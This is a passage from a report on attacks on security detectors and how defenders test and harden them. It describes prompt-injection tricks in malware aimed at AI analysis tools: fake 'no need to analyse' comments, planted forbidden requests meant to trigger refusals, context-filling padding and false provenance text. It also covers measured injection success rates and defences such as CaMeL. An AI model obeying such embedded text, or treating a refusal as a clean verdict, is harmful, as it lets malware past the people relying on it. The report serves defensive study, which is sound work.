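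The signatures' 75% is surprisingly high. They caught at most about 28% of the malware in the ordinary test set, even assuming that every file they labelled correctly was malicious. The rate was higher here partly because the copied material sometimes matched a signature itself, which made the file easier to catch. When attackers who knew the signatures chose material that matched none of them, the signatures stopped about as much as they would have without manipulation. Because these signatures are public, that lower rate is the safer one to plan with.

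Attacks also slowed the system down, even when they failed. Adding material makes a file larger and slower to analyse, and a file that gets past the first two stages requires about eight seconds of emulation. Ponte and colleagues suggest that an attacker might send many such files to overload the last stage, but they did not test this.

The experiment probably overstates how robust all the systems are. The attackers worked against the first two stages, or a substitute for them, and never adjusted their files in response to the complete system or tried to mislead the emulator. The team also didn't test packing, the method of hiding code that defeated PEberus. Running the program should help most against packing, so the emulator's small contribution here may not hold for other attacks.

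### Text that a language model obeys

Adding a language model to the chain introduces a different kind of error. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in the data it was supposed to examine. Suppose someone asks a model to translate a letter into French, and the letter contains the sentence "Please answer in German." The model might answer in German instead of translating the sentence as a human translator would.

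The cause is that applications give a model its task and its data as one piece of text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the model's output as F(p‖d), where p is the task, d is the data and ‖ joins them end to end. Nothing about joining them stops d from containing its own instructions.

Developers use markers to show the model which text came from the developer, the user or an outside source such as a web page. But the model learns to respect these markers during training, and no separate mechanism enforces them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) argues that attacks succeed when the model mistakes text from a source with little authority for text from a source with more. In malware analysis, the basic difficulty is that the attacker wrote most of what the model reads.

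### Malware written for AI analysts

Some malware now contains text aimed at AI analysis tools. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 such samples from four families, which Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Talos searches for this text with a tool that, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), uses information about files without downloading or running them. Because the samples came from a targeted search, they don't show how common the practice is.

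The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI systems that they don't need to analyse the file because it only calculates prime numbers, but the script contains no code that does so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. Copying the comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

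Fetterman reports that the best techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter from the same day, gives the 35% for the techniques in general, which makes the typical one sound more effective than Fetterman's wording supports. The figure is also a share of test runs, not a rate of successful intrusions. A defender could try to lower this share by analysing each file three times and acting on any alarm. If the runs were independent, all three would go wrong only about 4% of the time, but they would all contain the same misleading text, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

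Other attackers try to stop the analysis instead of changing its verdict. The security company ESET found a script from a Russia-aligned group with a comment that contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment was probably meant to make a language model refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. ESET also describes a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text that a model can process at once. Both tricks work if the surrounding system treats a missing answer as a sign that the file is safe, and ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks.

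Email attackers have tried a trick closer to the toy mail filter example of adding "meeting" to a message. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails that hid harmless text, in one case an entire romance novel, in letters too small for a person to see. The company that found the emails had not seen the trick succeed.

### Can defenders simply look for the text?

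Text must be readable to influence a language model. Fetterman concludes that defenders can always detect such text, and Cadieux advises security teams to flag commands addressed to analysis systems. Cadieux's advice is a good rule for the cases that Talos found, since there is little reason for an ordinary program to contain instructions on how an AI system should judge it. One stage can then block malware because it contains text meant to hide it from another stage.

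Text can mislead a model without containing a command. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) added a false description to malicious Windows programs that presented them as legitimate security software, without changing what the programs did. It compared this with text that openly told the model to give a different verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, originally classified 35 of 50 malicious programs as "malicious". The open command changed none of those 35 verdicts to "benign", while the false description changed 30.

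Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did better, but they often lowered the severity of their verdicts and their confidence even when they kept the correct label. Telling the weakest model to verify the file's claims roughly halved its benign verdicts, but it still called 42.9% of the malicious programs benign. The team used the same kind of false description throughout and did not adapt it to each program's results, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

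A rule that searches for commands would not flag these descriptions. A defender could still see the text but would have to establish that it is false, for example by checking whether the named company had digitally signed the program. Fetterman advises treating text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction. That addresses prompt injection in the strict sense, but an attacker can also supply false evidence.

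The same altered files also got past Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, in 10 of the 39 cases it had originally detected. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the files' changed structure and not to the story, which Defender doesn't interpret. One modification can therefore cause two detectors that work in different ways to fail on the same input.

### Old reading differences and new ones

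A comment aimed at a language model resembles the extra packet in an insertion attack, since the target computer ignores both. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that began with a long comment full of fake instructions, which the software running the program skipped. The attack on Magika similarly changed bytes that a PDF reader ignores but Magika reads.

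A defender can delete comments before a language model reads a script, just as a network detector can discard packets that the receiving computer would discard. However, comments sometimes help an analyst identify the author or purpose of a file. The defender also can't remove text that the program needs, such as the messages it displays, or the visible words of an email.

A more fundamental difference is that a language model can read every word of a file correctly and still go wrong by obeying an instruction in it, whereas a network detector that reassembles DANGER exactly as the computer does will match its signature. HTTP-Normalizer could rely on the formal grammar of web forms, but ordinary language has no grammar that separates text to be analysed from instructions to be followed.

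Defenders can still limit the damage by choosing what the language model is allowed to decide. Suppose other stages flag 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and a language model then reviews those alerts. If text embedded in the files makes it dismiss 35% of the alerts, another 315 files get through, for a total of 415. If the model can only add alerts, an attacker can at worst make it useless, and the total stays at 100. ESET similarly advises against letting any single language model declare code safe. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, adds that some other layers may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. But a model that can only add alerts can't dismiss false ones for analysts, which is often why defenders use one.

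## Which defences work, and what do they guarantee?

Letting a language model add alerts but not remove them protects a system by design, even against attacks nobody has tried. Many other defences make a model harder to fool without ruling out any attack, and the evidence for them is a test score. A defender choosing between them needs to know which attackers each one covers and what drawbacks it has when nobody is attacking.

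### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the training program manipulates the examples while the model learns from them. Mądry and colleagues described it in 2017 as two nested problems, known together as a minimax problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over every x′ in P(x) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, L is again the loss, and P(x) is the set of permitted versions of x. The inner search, usually PGD, looks for the version with the highest loss under the current model. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that version. The program then replaces the altered inputs with newly computed ones, because the old ones may no longer be the worst for the updated model.

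Suppose a model scores inputs using a weighted sum of features. One feature is on average 1 higher in harmful inputs than in harmless ones, and 1,000 others are each only 0.05 higher. Ordinary training gives weight to all of them because the weak features together provide useful evidence. But if an attacker can lower every feature by 0.1, that change is twice the average difference in each weak feature and only a tenth of the difference in the strong one. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights of the weak features toward zero. This makes the model harder to fool, but it also discards real information, so the model makes more mistakes on unmanipulated inputs.

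Training also takes much longer. A ten-step inner search adds ten forward and backward passes through the network to the one an ordinary update needs, so each update takes about 11 times as much computation. More training doesn't always help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that accuracy under attack rises sharply when the program first reduces the size of its weight updates, then falls as training continues.

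A one-step inner search needs only two passes per update, but it can fail badly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared a one-step method with a ten-step method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the one-step method reached 22.68% accuracy under attack and the ten-step method 23.78%. At 32/255, the figures were 0% and 4.13%. The one-step model had probably learned to withstand single steps but still made the errors that a longer search finds.

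### The best scores so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack and lowers a model's score if somebody finds a better attack. In April 2026, its best model for CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. An ordinary network scored 94.78% and 0%, and one trained by Mądry and colleagues' original method scored 87.14% and 44.04%. Defences have improved considerably since then, but the leading model still mislabels more than a quarter of the images under changes that people would barely notice. Its training used 300 million synthetic images on top of the 50,000 that CIFAR-10 supplies.

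The best scores depend on the image set and on how the attacker may change the images. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's table for that set, and the L2 figures come from the model collection that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the leaderboard.

| Images and permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
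| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

None of these figures is a guarantee, because both the training and the test rely on searches that can miss the most damaging change to an input. The model now second on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack suited to its design reduced that to 73.10%. The leaderboard, run by Croce and colleagues, generally excludes models that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimisation for each input, because these features often hinder gradient attacks without making the model much more robust.

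The leading model's apparent loss of only one percentage point of ordinary accuracy comes from a comparison with a smaller ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the permitted change. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

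On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, which raises the error rate from roughly 5% to 12.5%. These averages include many older models, so they overstate how much accuracy the best current methods lose. But because of the base-rate problem, even a few extra points of error could be too many for a security detector.

### Why a fixed collection of attacks is weaker

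A defender could skip the inner search by collecting some manipulated inputs once and adding them to the training data. Suppose the owner of the toy mail filter collects spam with the word "meeting" added, labels it as spam and retrains. The weight of "meeting" rises from −1 to 0, so adding it no longer helps the spammer. If "agenda" still has a negative weight, the spammer switches to that word. Adversarial training would have tried "agenda" in the next round, because it searches for the word that most helps the spammer under the current weights.

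Malware defenders often train on fixed collections of attack variants because each step of a search during training would have to produce a program that still works. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) explains that checking this usually requires running every variant in a sandbox. Rullo argues that training on such variants protects only against the patterns included, and that including every pattern would take too long. Some earlier evaluations hid this limitation by using the same attacks for training and testing. Rullo's own method generates artificial points in a detector's internal feature space instead of building files. This takes much less computation, but the points may not correspond to any real program.

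### Certifying a result by voting

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for almost any classifier. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every feature. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, and p is above one half, no change with an L2 length below R can alter the result, where

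R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and in this example up to 10% of them get a different label. In the worst case for the defender, that 10% all lies on one side, behind a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations (a distance of 0.64) from the centre. Moving the input 0.64 toward the boundary would put half of the cloud behind it. After any shorter move, most of the copies would still get the original label. If the 10% were arranged any other way, the attacker would have to move the input at least as far.

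| Noise (σ) | Radius if p = 0.6 | Radius if p = 0.9 | Radius if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the copies harder to classify. If doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1 lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.52.

The defender has to estimate p from a sample, which takes time. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to about 1.9. A mail server could hardly run its classifier that many times on every message.

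The guarantee leaves out a lot:

- It says that the label won't change, and the label may be wrong to begin with.
- It covers the vote, so the underlying classifier is as easy to fool as before if somebody uses it alone.
- It carries a small chance of error because the copies are a sample.
- It covers only changes shorter than the radius. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly moves each value by about 3 of its 256 levels. RobustBench's 8/255 limit allows 8 levels.

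The last point matters most for malware, since an attacker can add megabytes to a file without breaking it. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) consider guarantees for small changes unrealistic for malware, and say that an earlier use of smoothing on Windows malware significantly reduced accuracy.

Other certification methods can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. One small network on RobustBench, published in 2020, has a proven accuracy of 32.24% within the 8/255 limit. The strongest attack tried lowers its measured accuracy only to 32.64%, so its robustness within that limit is known almost exactly. However, the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

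### Scores that can only rise

A monotone detector is suited to defending against attackers who can add as much content as they like, because added content can never lower its score. The toy mail filter becomes monotone if its owner changes the weight of "meeting" from −1 to 0 and allows no other negative weights. A message with "prize" and "winner" then scores at least 3.5, above the threshold of 3, however many words the spammer adds. This guarantee holds even if the spammer knows every weight and can send unlimited queries.

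It fails once the attacker can remove something. Deleting "winner" lowers the score to 2, and the filter lets the message through. Misspelling the word has the same effect, since it replaces a word the filter recognises with one it doesn't. Packing can evade a malware scanner in the same way by hiding the malicious code, as it did with PEberus. Microsoft, which has used monotone models in its cloud-based malware protection, says attackers can't evade them by adding clean features but could by removing malicious ones.

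Monotonicity also works for detectors that watch a program run. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, new lines in a program's activity log can raise the estimated probability that it is malicious but never lower it. Harmless-looking activity therefore can't cancel an earlier warning, but a harmless program can't lower its score either, however long it runs.

Monotone detectors are less accurate because evidence of harmlessness no longer counts. For example, the original mail filter gives a newsletter about the winner of a prize at a company meeting a score of 2.5 and delivers it, while the monotone filter gives it 3.5 and blocks it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) call this loss the "cost of security" in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. Their monotone detector, trained and tested on over a million Windows programs,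 caught 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. They report that detection dropped by about 13% compared with an ordinary classifier.

### Reducing the cost

Some of the loss comes from how a detector represents its input. A harmless app may have every feature of a malicious app, plus others. A monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) found that this problem affects 32% of Android malware when detectors use the customary 10,000 features. The share falls to 3% when detectors can use every text string that the feature extractor produces.

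The MalSets detector can process strings that were not in its training data. A language-processing model turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list into 200 signals. For each signal, MalSets keeps only the highest value from any string in the app. It then multiplies each of the 200 values by a weight that can't be negative and adds the results.

Keeping only the highest signal prevents added content from diluting the evidence. Suppose one malicious feature gives a signal of 0.9 and each added harmless feature gives −0.3. If the detector summed the signals, three harmless features would cancel the malicious one, but the maximum would stay at 0.9.

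Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on Google Play apps from 30 months after the training and validation periods, retraining it monthly with 400 newly labelled apps. Five kinds of attack, including one with full knowledge of the model, could add up to 100 pieces of code to each malicious app. None evaded MalSets. The proof already guaranteed this result for additions, so the loss in detection performance is more informative. MalSets scored 38.4 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A version without the monotone restriction scored 48.1.

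The monotonicity restriction reduced the F1 score of MalSets by 20%, compared with 23% for a weighted sum, 37% for gradient-boosted trees and 65% for a standard neural network. All the detectors had low F1 scores, partly because new apps keep changing. Of the distinct strings in the test period, 85% never appeared in the training year. The test excluded removal and disguised code, both of which Herzog and colleagues acknowledge attackers can use.

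### Choosing features that an attacker cannot lower

A monotone model needs features that never decrease when bytes are added to a file. If 30 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, adding 100 bytes with other values cuts that value's share from 30% to 15%. This lowers any score that rises with the share, even though nothing was removed. The count of bytes with that value would stay at 30.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector is robust if no permitted edit can lower any feature and no increase in a feature can lower the score. They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone model on suitably transformed features. The proof shows that such features exist but doesn't provide a practical way to find them.

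The 2025 detector ERDALT tries to learn, from examples of attacks, combinations of features that an attacker's edits cannot lower. For example, if an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the count of each function changes but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer learns combinations that no observed edit lowers, and passes them to a monotone network, whose score never falls when its inputs rise. Because the first layer only adds and subtracts weighted features, edits that individually don't lower these combinations don't lower them together either. ERDALT could guarantee that edits never lower its score if the defender knew every possible effect of an edit on the features. It had only 1,033 altered files to learn from, so its developers call it empirically robust.

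The team ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious Windows programs that each detector had caught. The last column shows the share that the detector still caught under all eight attacks. For ordinary detection, the team reports ROC AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Withstood all attacks |
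|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary features | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network, ordinary features | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest, features that no known attack lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Gradient-boosted trees, 40 features chosen by experts | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone gradient-boosted trees, the same 40 features | 76.2% | 100% |

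The monotone network on ordinary features was easier to evade than the unrestricted one, because its features included percentages that attackers can lower by adding content. Most of the robustness came from careful choice of features. On the experts' 40 features, ordinary trees withstood 99% of the attacks. Adding the monotone restriction, which is needed for a guarantee, raised this to 100% but reduced ROC AUC by 16 points.

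ERDALT also did worse than the random forest on both measures. But even with 200 successes out of 200, the forest's true evasion rate could be as high as about 1.5%, and it has no proof covering attacks outside the test.

ROC AUC averages over every possible threshold, so these results don't show how much malware ERDALT would catch at a tolerable false positive rate. Incer and colleagues' result, 62% of malware detected at a 1% false positive rate, is more informative for a team deciding whether to use a monotone detector, though it comes from an older model and different data.

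### Filtering and training for language models

An input filter checks text for injected instructions before the main language model receives it. A filter that catches 95% of injections and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless documents would block about five harmless documents a day for an assistant that reads 500. An attacker who tried 20 independent variants of an injection would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. A filter is still useful against copied attacks, such as the comment that Talos found in ten scripts.

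Developers can also train the main model to ignore injected instructions, which avoids running a separate filter. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on five open models. Each training example paired a clean request with a version containing an injection. BCT trained the model to give the same answer to both, while ACT trained it to have the same internal activity just before it began to answer.

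Both methods worked well against prepared attacks on most of the models. The team then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT had done better than ACT against the prepared attacks. In one of those tests, the attack success rate was 4.4% for BCT and 29.6% for ACT. BCT did worse against the trained attacker, with a rate of 57.4% compared with 37.0% for ACT. Neither method held up on Gemma-4-E4B.

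The problem with fixed collections appears here too, because both defences were trained on injections written in advance. ACT reduced the danger more in most cases, but it usually also lowered performance on ordinary tasks somewhat more. Even so, an assistant that obeys 37% of a determined attacker's injections should not have access to a bank account.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some designs assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, so they restrict what can happen next. Suppose a user asks an assistant to add a meeting from Ann's email to the calendar. One language model receives only the user's request and writes the steps: open the email, extract the date, create the entry. A second model reads the email but cannot use other tools and can return only a date. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the second model cannot do this,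 and the plan has no step that forwards anything.

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It runs the plan as a program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Ordinary software then checks every action against security rules. For example, a rule could stop the assistant from sending a private file to an address found in an outside email. An attacker can't override the rule through the wording of the email, because the software doesn't interpret the email as language.

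The protection covers only actions, so false information can still get through. Ann's email could give the wrong date, and the assistant would put it in the calendar. The rules also have to be right. If they allow the assistant to send files to any address in the user's contacts, an attacker who gets their address into the contacts can receive those files.

These designs are less useful when the next step depends on the content of the text. For example, a user might ask an assistant to read a message from the landlord and do whatever it requires. The system can't plan the right steps until it has read the message, but whoever wrote the message can then choose those steps. The system can ask the user to approve each action, but frequent requests slow the work down and encourage people to approve without reading. Returning only dates, numbers or choices from a list is safer than returning free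 text, but rules out tasks such as drafting a reply.

### Comparing the promises

| Defence | What it promises | Which attackers it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A measured improvement, with no guarantee | Those who make changes similar to the ones in training | About 11 times the computation with ten steps, and lower ordinary accuracy |
| Randomised smoothing | The vote will not change within a radius, apart from a small sampling error | Anyone who stays within the radius, even with full knowledge | Many runs per input, and lower ordinary accuracy |
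| Monotone detector | Additions never lower the score | Anyone who only adds, even with full knowledge | More false alarms or missed malware |
| Features that are hard to change | A measured improvement, or a guarantee if the model is also monotone | Those who cannot lower the chosen features | Lost information, and expert work or examples of attacks |
| Input filter or training against injections | A measured improvement, with no guarantee | Mainly those who use familiar injections | Blocked documents or weaker performance on some tasks |
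| Limits on a language model's actions | Forbidden actions stay blocked if the rules and software are correct | Anyone who controls the text, even if the model obeys it | Tasks that the system cannot do or must ask about |

Normalising traffic and learning from written rules, as AMIDES does, solve different problems and can work alongside any of these.

Whether a guarantee is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. In a further test by Herzog and colleagues, the attacker knew the model fully and altered every malicious app. MalSets kept its F1 score of 38.4. The version without the monotone restriction fell from 48.1 to between 30.3 and 36.7, depending on the attacker's strategy, even though the altered apps were available for its monthly retraining. The guarantee therefore lowered the F1 score by about 10 points without attacks and raised it by 2 to 8 points when every malicious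 app was altered. If such attacks are rare, the guarantee is not worth the lower score unless the few malicious apps that get through would do exceptional damage.

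## How does a defender run a robustness test?

Most defences have no guarantee, so a defender has to judge them by a test score. A good test starts with the steps that take the least effort. The defender first states the threat model, decides what counts as a successful attack, and measures how the system performs on ordinary inputs. Testers then replay known attacks, search automatically for new ones, and bring in skilled people to attack the system. After fixing the weaknesses they found, the defender tests again with attacks that weren't used to make the fixes.

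### Setting the terms

A company testing the toy mail filter might use a threat model that lets a spammer add 20 words, misspell any word, and send 1,000 trial messages to see which ones arrive. For written rules, the threat model needs a list of changes that keep an attack working, such as the synonyms and reordered options that evaded Sigma rules. The threat model doesn't measure the detector's robustness, but it is needed to interpret the later results. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack outside the stated limits may show that a defence has little practical use, but it doesn't refute a claim that the defence works within those limits.

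The success criterion should cover the attacker's whole goal. For example, an altered spam message should count as a success only if it reaches the inbox and a reader can still understand the offer. Otherwise, testers would also count gibberish that reaches the inbox. Testers should choose the denominator of the success rate before they see any results, because that choice can change the rate substantially.

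Next, the company measures how much ordinary spam the filter catches and how many legitimate messages it blocks. If the filter uses written rules, the company also checks that each rule catches the attack it describes. Some defences refuse to classify suspicious inputs, and for these Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how accuracy on ordinary inputs changes with the threshold for refusal. These measurements don't show how far detection will fall under attack.

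### Known attacks, then new ones

Replaying stored attacks takes little effort, and doing it after every software update shows whether an old weakness has returned. A stored attack that works shows that the detector is vulnerable to it, but it is much less informative if they all fail, because the developers may have used the same attacks to write the rules or train the model.

An automatic search tries many more inputs than a person could. It can test rules by generating equivalent commands or using differential fuzzing, and models by using a gradient attack or random search. But a search only makes the kinds of change its author programmed. One that only reorders a command's options will never replace `-l` with the equivalent `--loud`.

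Skilled people can think of new ways to change an input. The team that beat PEberus, for example, hid the malicious code inside another program instead of adjusting the file's features one by one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that people also find worse failures in language models than automated methods do. Many successful attacks use persuasion or a conversation over several turns, which are hard to optimise automatically.

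Language-model agents may take over some of this work. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by a team led by Nicholas Carlini, in which the best agent succeeded on 75% of practice tasks but only 13% of tasks involving real defence code. Current agents can probably do better. Whether the attacker is a person or an agent, failure depends on the attacker's skill and available time, so it doesn't establish a general success rate.

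A repair should address the cause of a failure, not just the example that revealed it. Suppose testers get spam past a company's filter by writing "pr1ze". The company could add that spelling to its list, or it could convert digits that look like letters before scoring any message. Either repair would pass a retest with "pr1ze", but that retest wouldn't show whether "priize" gets through. To find that out, a tester who knows how the repaired filter works has to search again for ways past it. The company also has to measure false alarms again, because converting digits might turn harmless product codes into suspicious words.

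### Is the attack working?

A search can fail because the detector is robust or because the search is faulty. Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that help tell the two cases apart, including the following.

| Check | Result that suggests a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| Allow larger changes | Success doesn't rise, or never reaches 100% |
| Replace one large step with many small ones | The one-step attack works better |
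| Double the number of steps | Success rises, so the first search stopped too early |
| Run an attack that doesn't use gradients | It works better than the gradient attack |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes per input | They work better than the gradient attack |
| Attack a similar model without the defence | The attack still fails |

The first check works because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole input. If an attack can't fool an image classifier even when it is allowed to turn every picture solid grey, the attack must be faulty. The fourth check looks for gradient masking, in which a defence hides the slope that an attack follows but the misleading inputs still exist. The last check also works for written rules, because testers can switch off a rule and confirm that the altered command still does its damage.

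Testers can also build a model with a deliberate weakness and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) argues for "active" tests, which check whether an attack is strong enough to test a particular defence. An attack that fails will probably overstate robustness, but passing doesn't prove that it finds every weakness. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their own checklist.

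### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow this advice could overestimate robustness. One reason was that testers had to tune the attacks for each new defence. AutoAttack removes those choices by running four attacks on image classifiers with fixed settings:

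- APGD, an automatic version of PGD, tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, the loss that most classifiers use in training.
- A second version of APGD uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, also aiming at nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and sees only the model's scores.

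An image counts as correctly classified under attack only if all four fail.

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout, which may be too large to settle on a peak in the loss or too small to reach one. APGD starts with a step size of twice the permitted change and checks its progress at set points, the first three of which come after steps 22, 41 and 57 in a 100-step run. At each check, it halves the step size and returns to the best input found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better inputs.

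The second loss deals with extremely confident models, which also hampered Carlini and Wagner when they based an attack on probabilities. Suppose a model gives three labels raw scores of 5, 4 and 1, and the first label is correct. Converted into probabilities, these scores give the correct label a 72% probability. If the designer multiplies every score by 1,000, the model makes the same decisions, but the computer rounds the correct label's probability to 100% and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero.

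Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by comparing the raw scores, or logits, with each other:

DLR = −(correct label's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the scores 5, 4 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 does not change it. The loss becomes positive when another label scores higher than the correct one. The version for attacks that target a chosen label has a slightly different denominator.

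The choice of loss mattered more than the step size in Croce and Hein's comparison of 43 models under an L∞ limit. With the cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD, which adapts its step size, lowered that only to 54.00%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack became the standard because it exposed these errors with a moderate amount of computation and gave everyone the same test. Developers, who had little incentive to break their own defences, no longer had to choose the attack settings.

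Bunzel describes RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack, as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses specific to a new defence. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Talluri cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that did better on 16 of 20 models. AutoAttack is even less sufficient for malware or network traffic, which must still work after an attacker modifies it.

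### One limit or a whole curve?

A leaderboard score usually gives accuracy at one size of change, such as 8/255 per pixel value, while a curve shows accuracy at every size. Scionis and colleagues found that the choice of size often determines which defence looks better. They used AutoAttack to rank 20 defences for CIFAR-10, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the L2 limit varied. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, all ten defences moved by at least two places as the L∞ limit varied.

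Two of the CIFAR-10 models show how this happens. At the usual L2 limit of 0.5, one scored 71.1% under AutoAttack and the other 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger limit, beyond which the second model does better. Scionis and colleagues also score each model's whole curve. They compare the area under it with that of an imaginary model that withstands, on each image, the largest change any tested model withstood. The second model scores slightly higher on this measure, with 60.4% compared with 59.5%.

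Changes in rank can exaggerate differences in robustness. Half of the 20 models had whole-curve L2 scores between 55% and 61%, so a small difference could move a model five places. The whole-curve score also gives weight to large input changes that may be outside a defender's threat model, but a defender who has the curve can read it at the sizes that matter. For a malware scanner, the horizontal axis might show the number of edits or queries instead of a distance.

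Curves can also save work, because a longer search can only lower them. Testers can run a short search on a new model and stop if its curve is already below an established model's curve from a full search. In one example, this saved two-thirds of the computation. The comparison applies only to the attacks used, since a new kind of attack might lower the established model's curve further.

Scionis and colleagues built their curves entirely from gradient attacks, which gradient masking can mislead. At the standard L∞ limit, AutoAttack was also stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points on the 13 models they held out for testing. It makes sense to report a curve and also run AutoAttack, including its gradient-free part, at the perturbation sizes that matter most.

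### The same attack in different software

Testers usually download attacks from a software library, and the choice of library can affect the result. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. It allowed each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Giving every attack the same number of steps would be unfair, because some use more passes per step. Earlier papers had often compared attacks on different models, at different limits, and with different amounts of computation.

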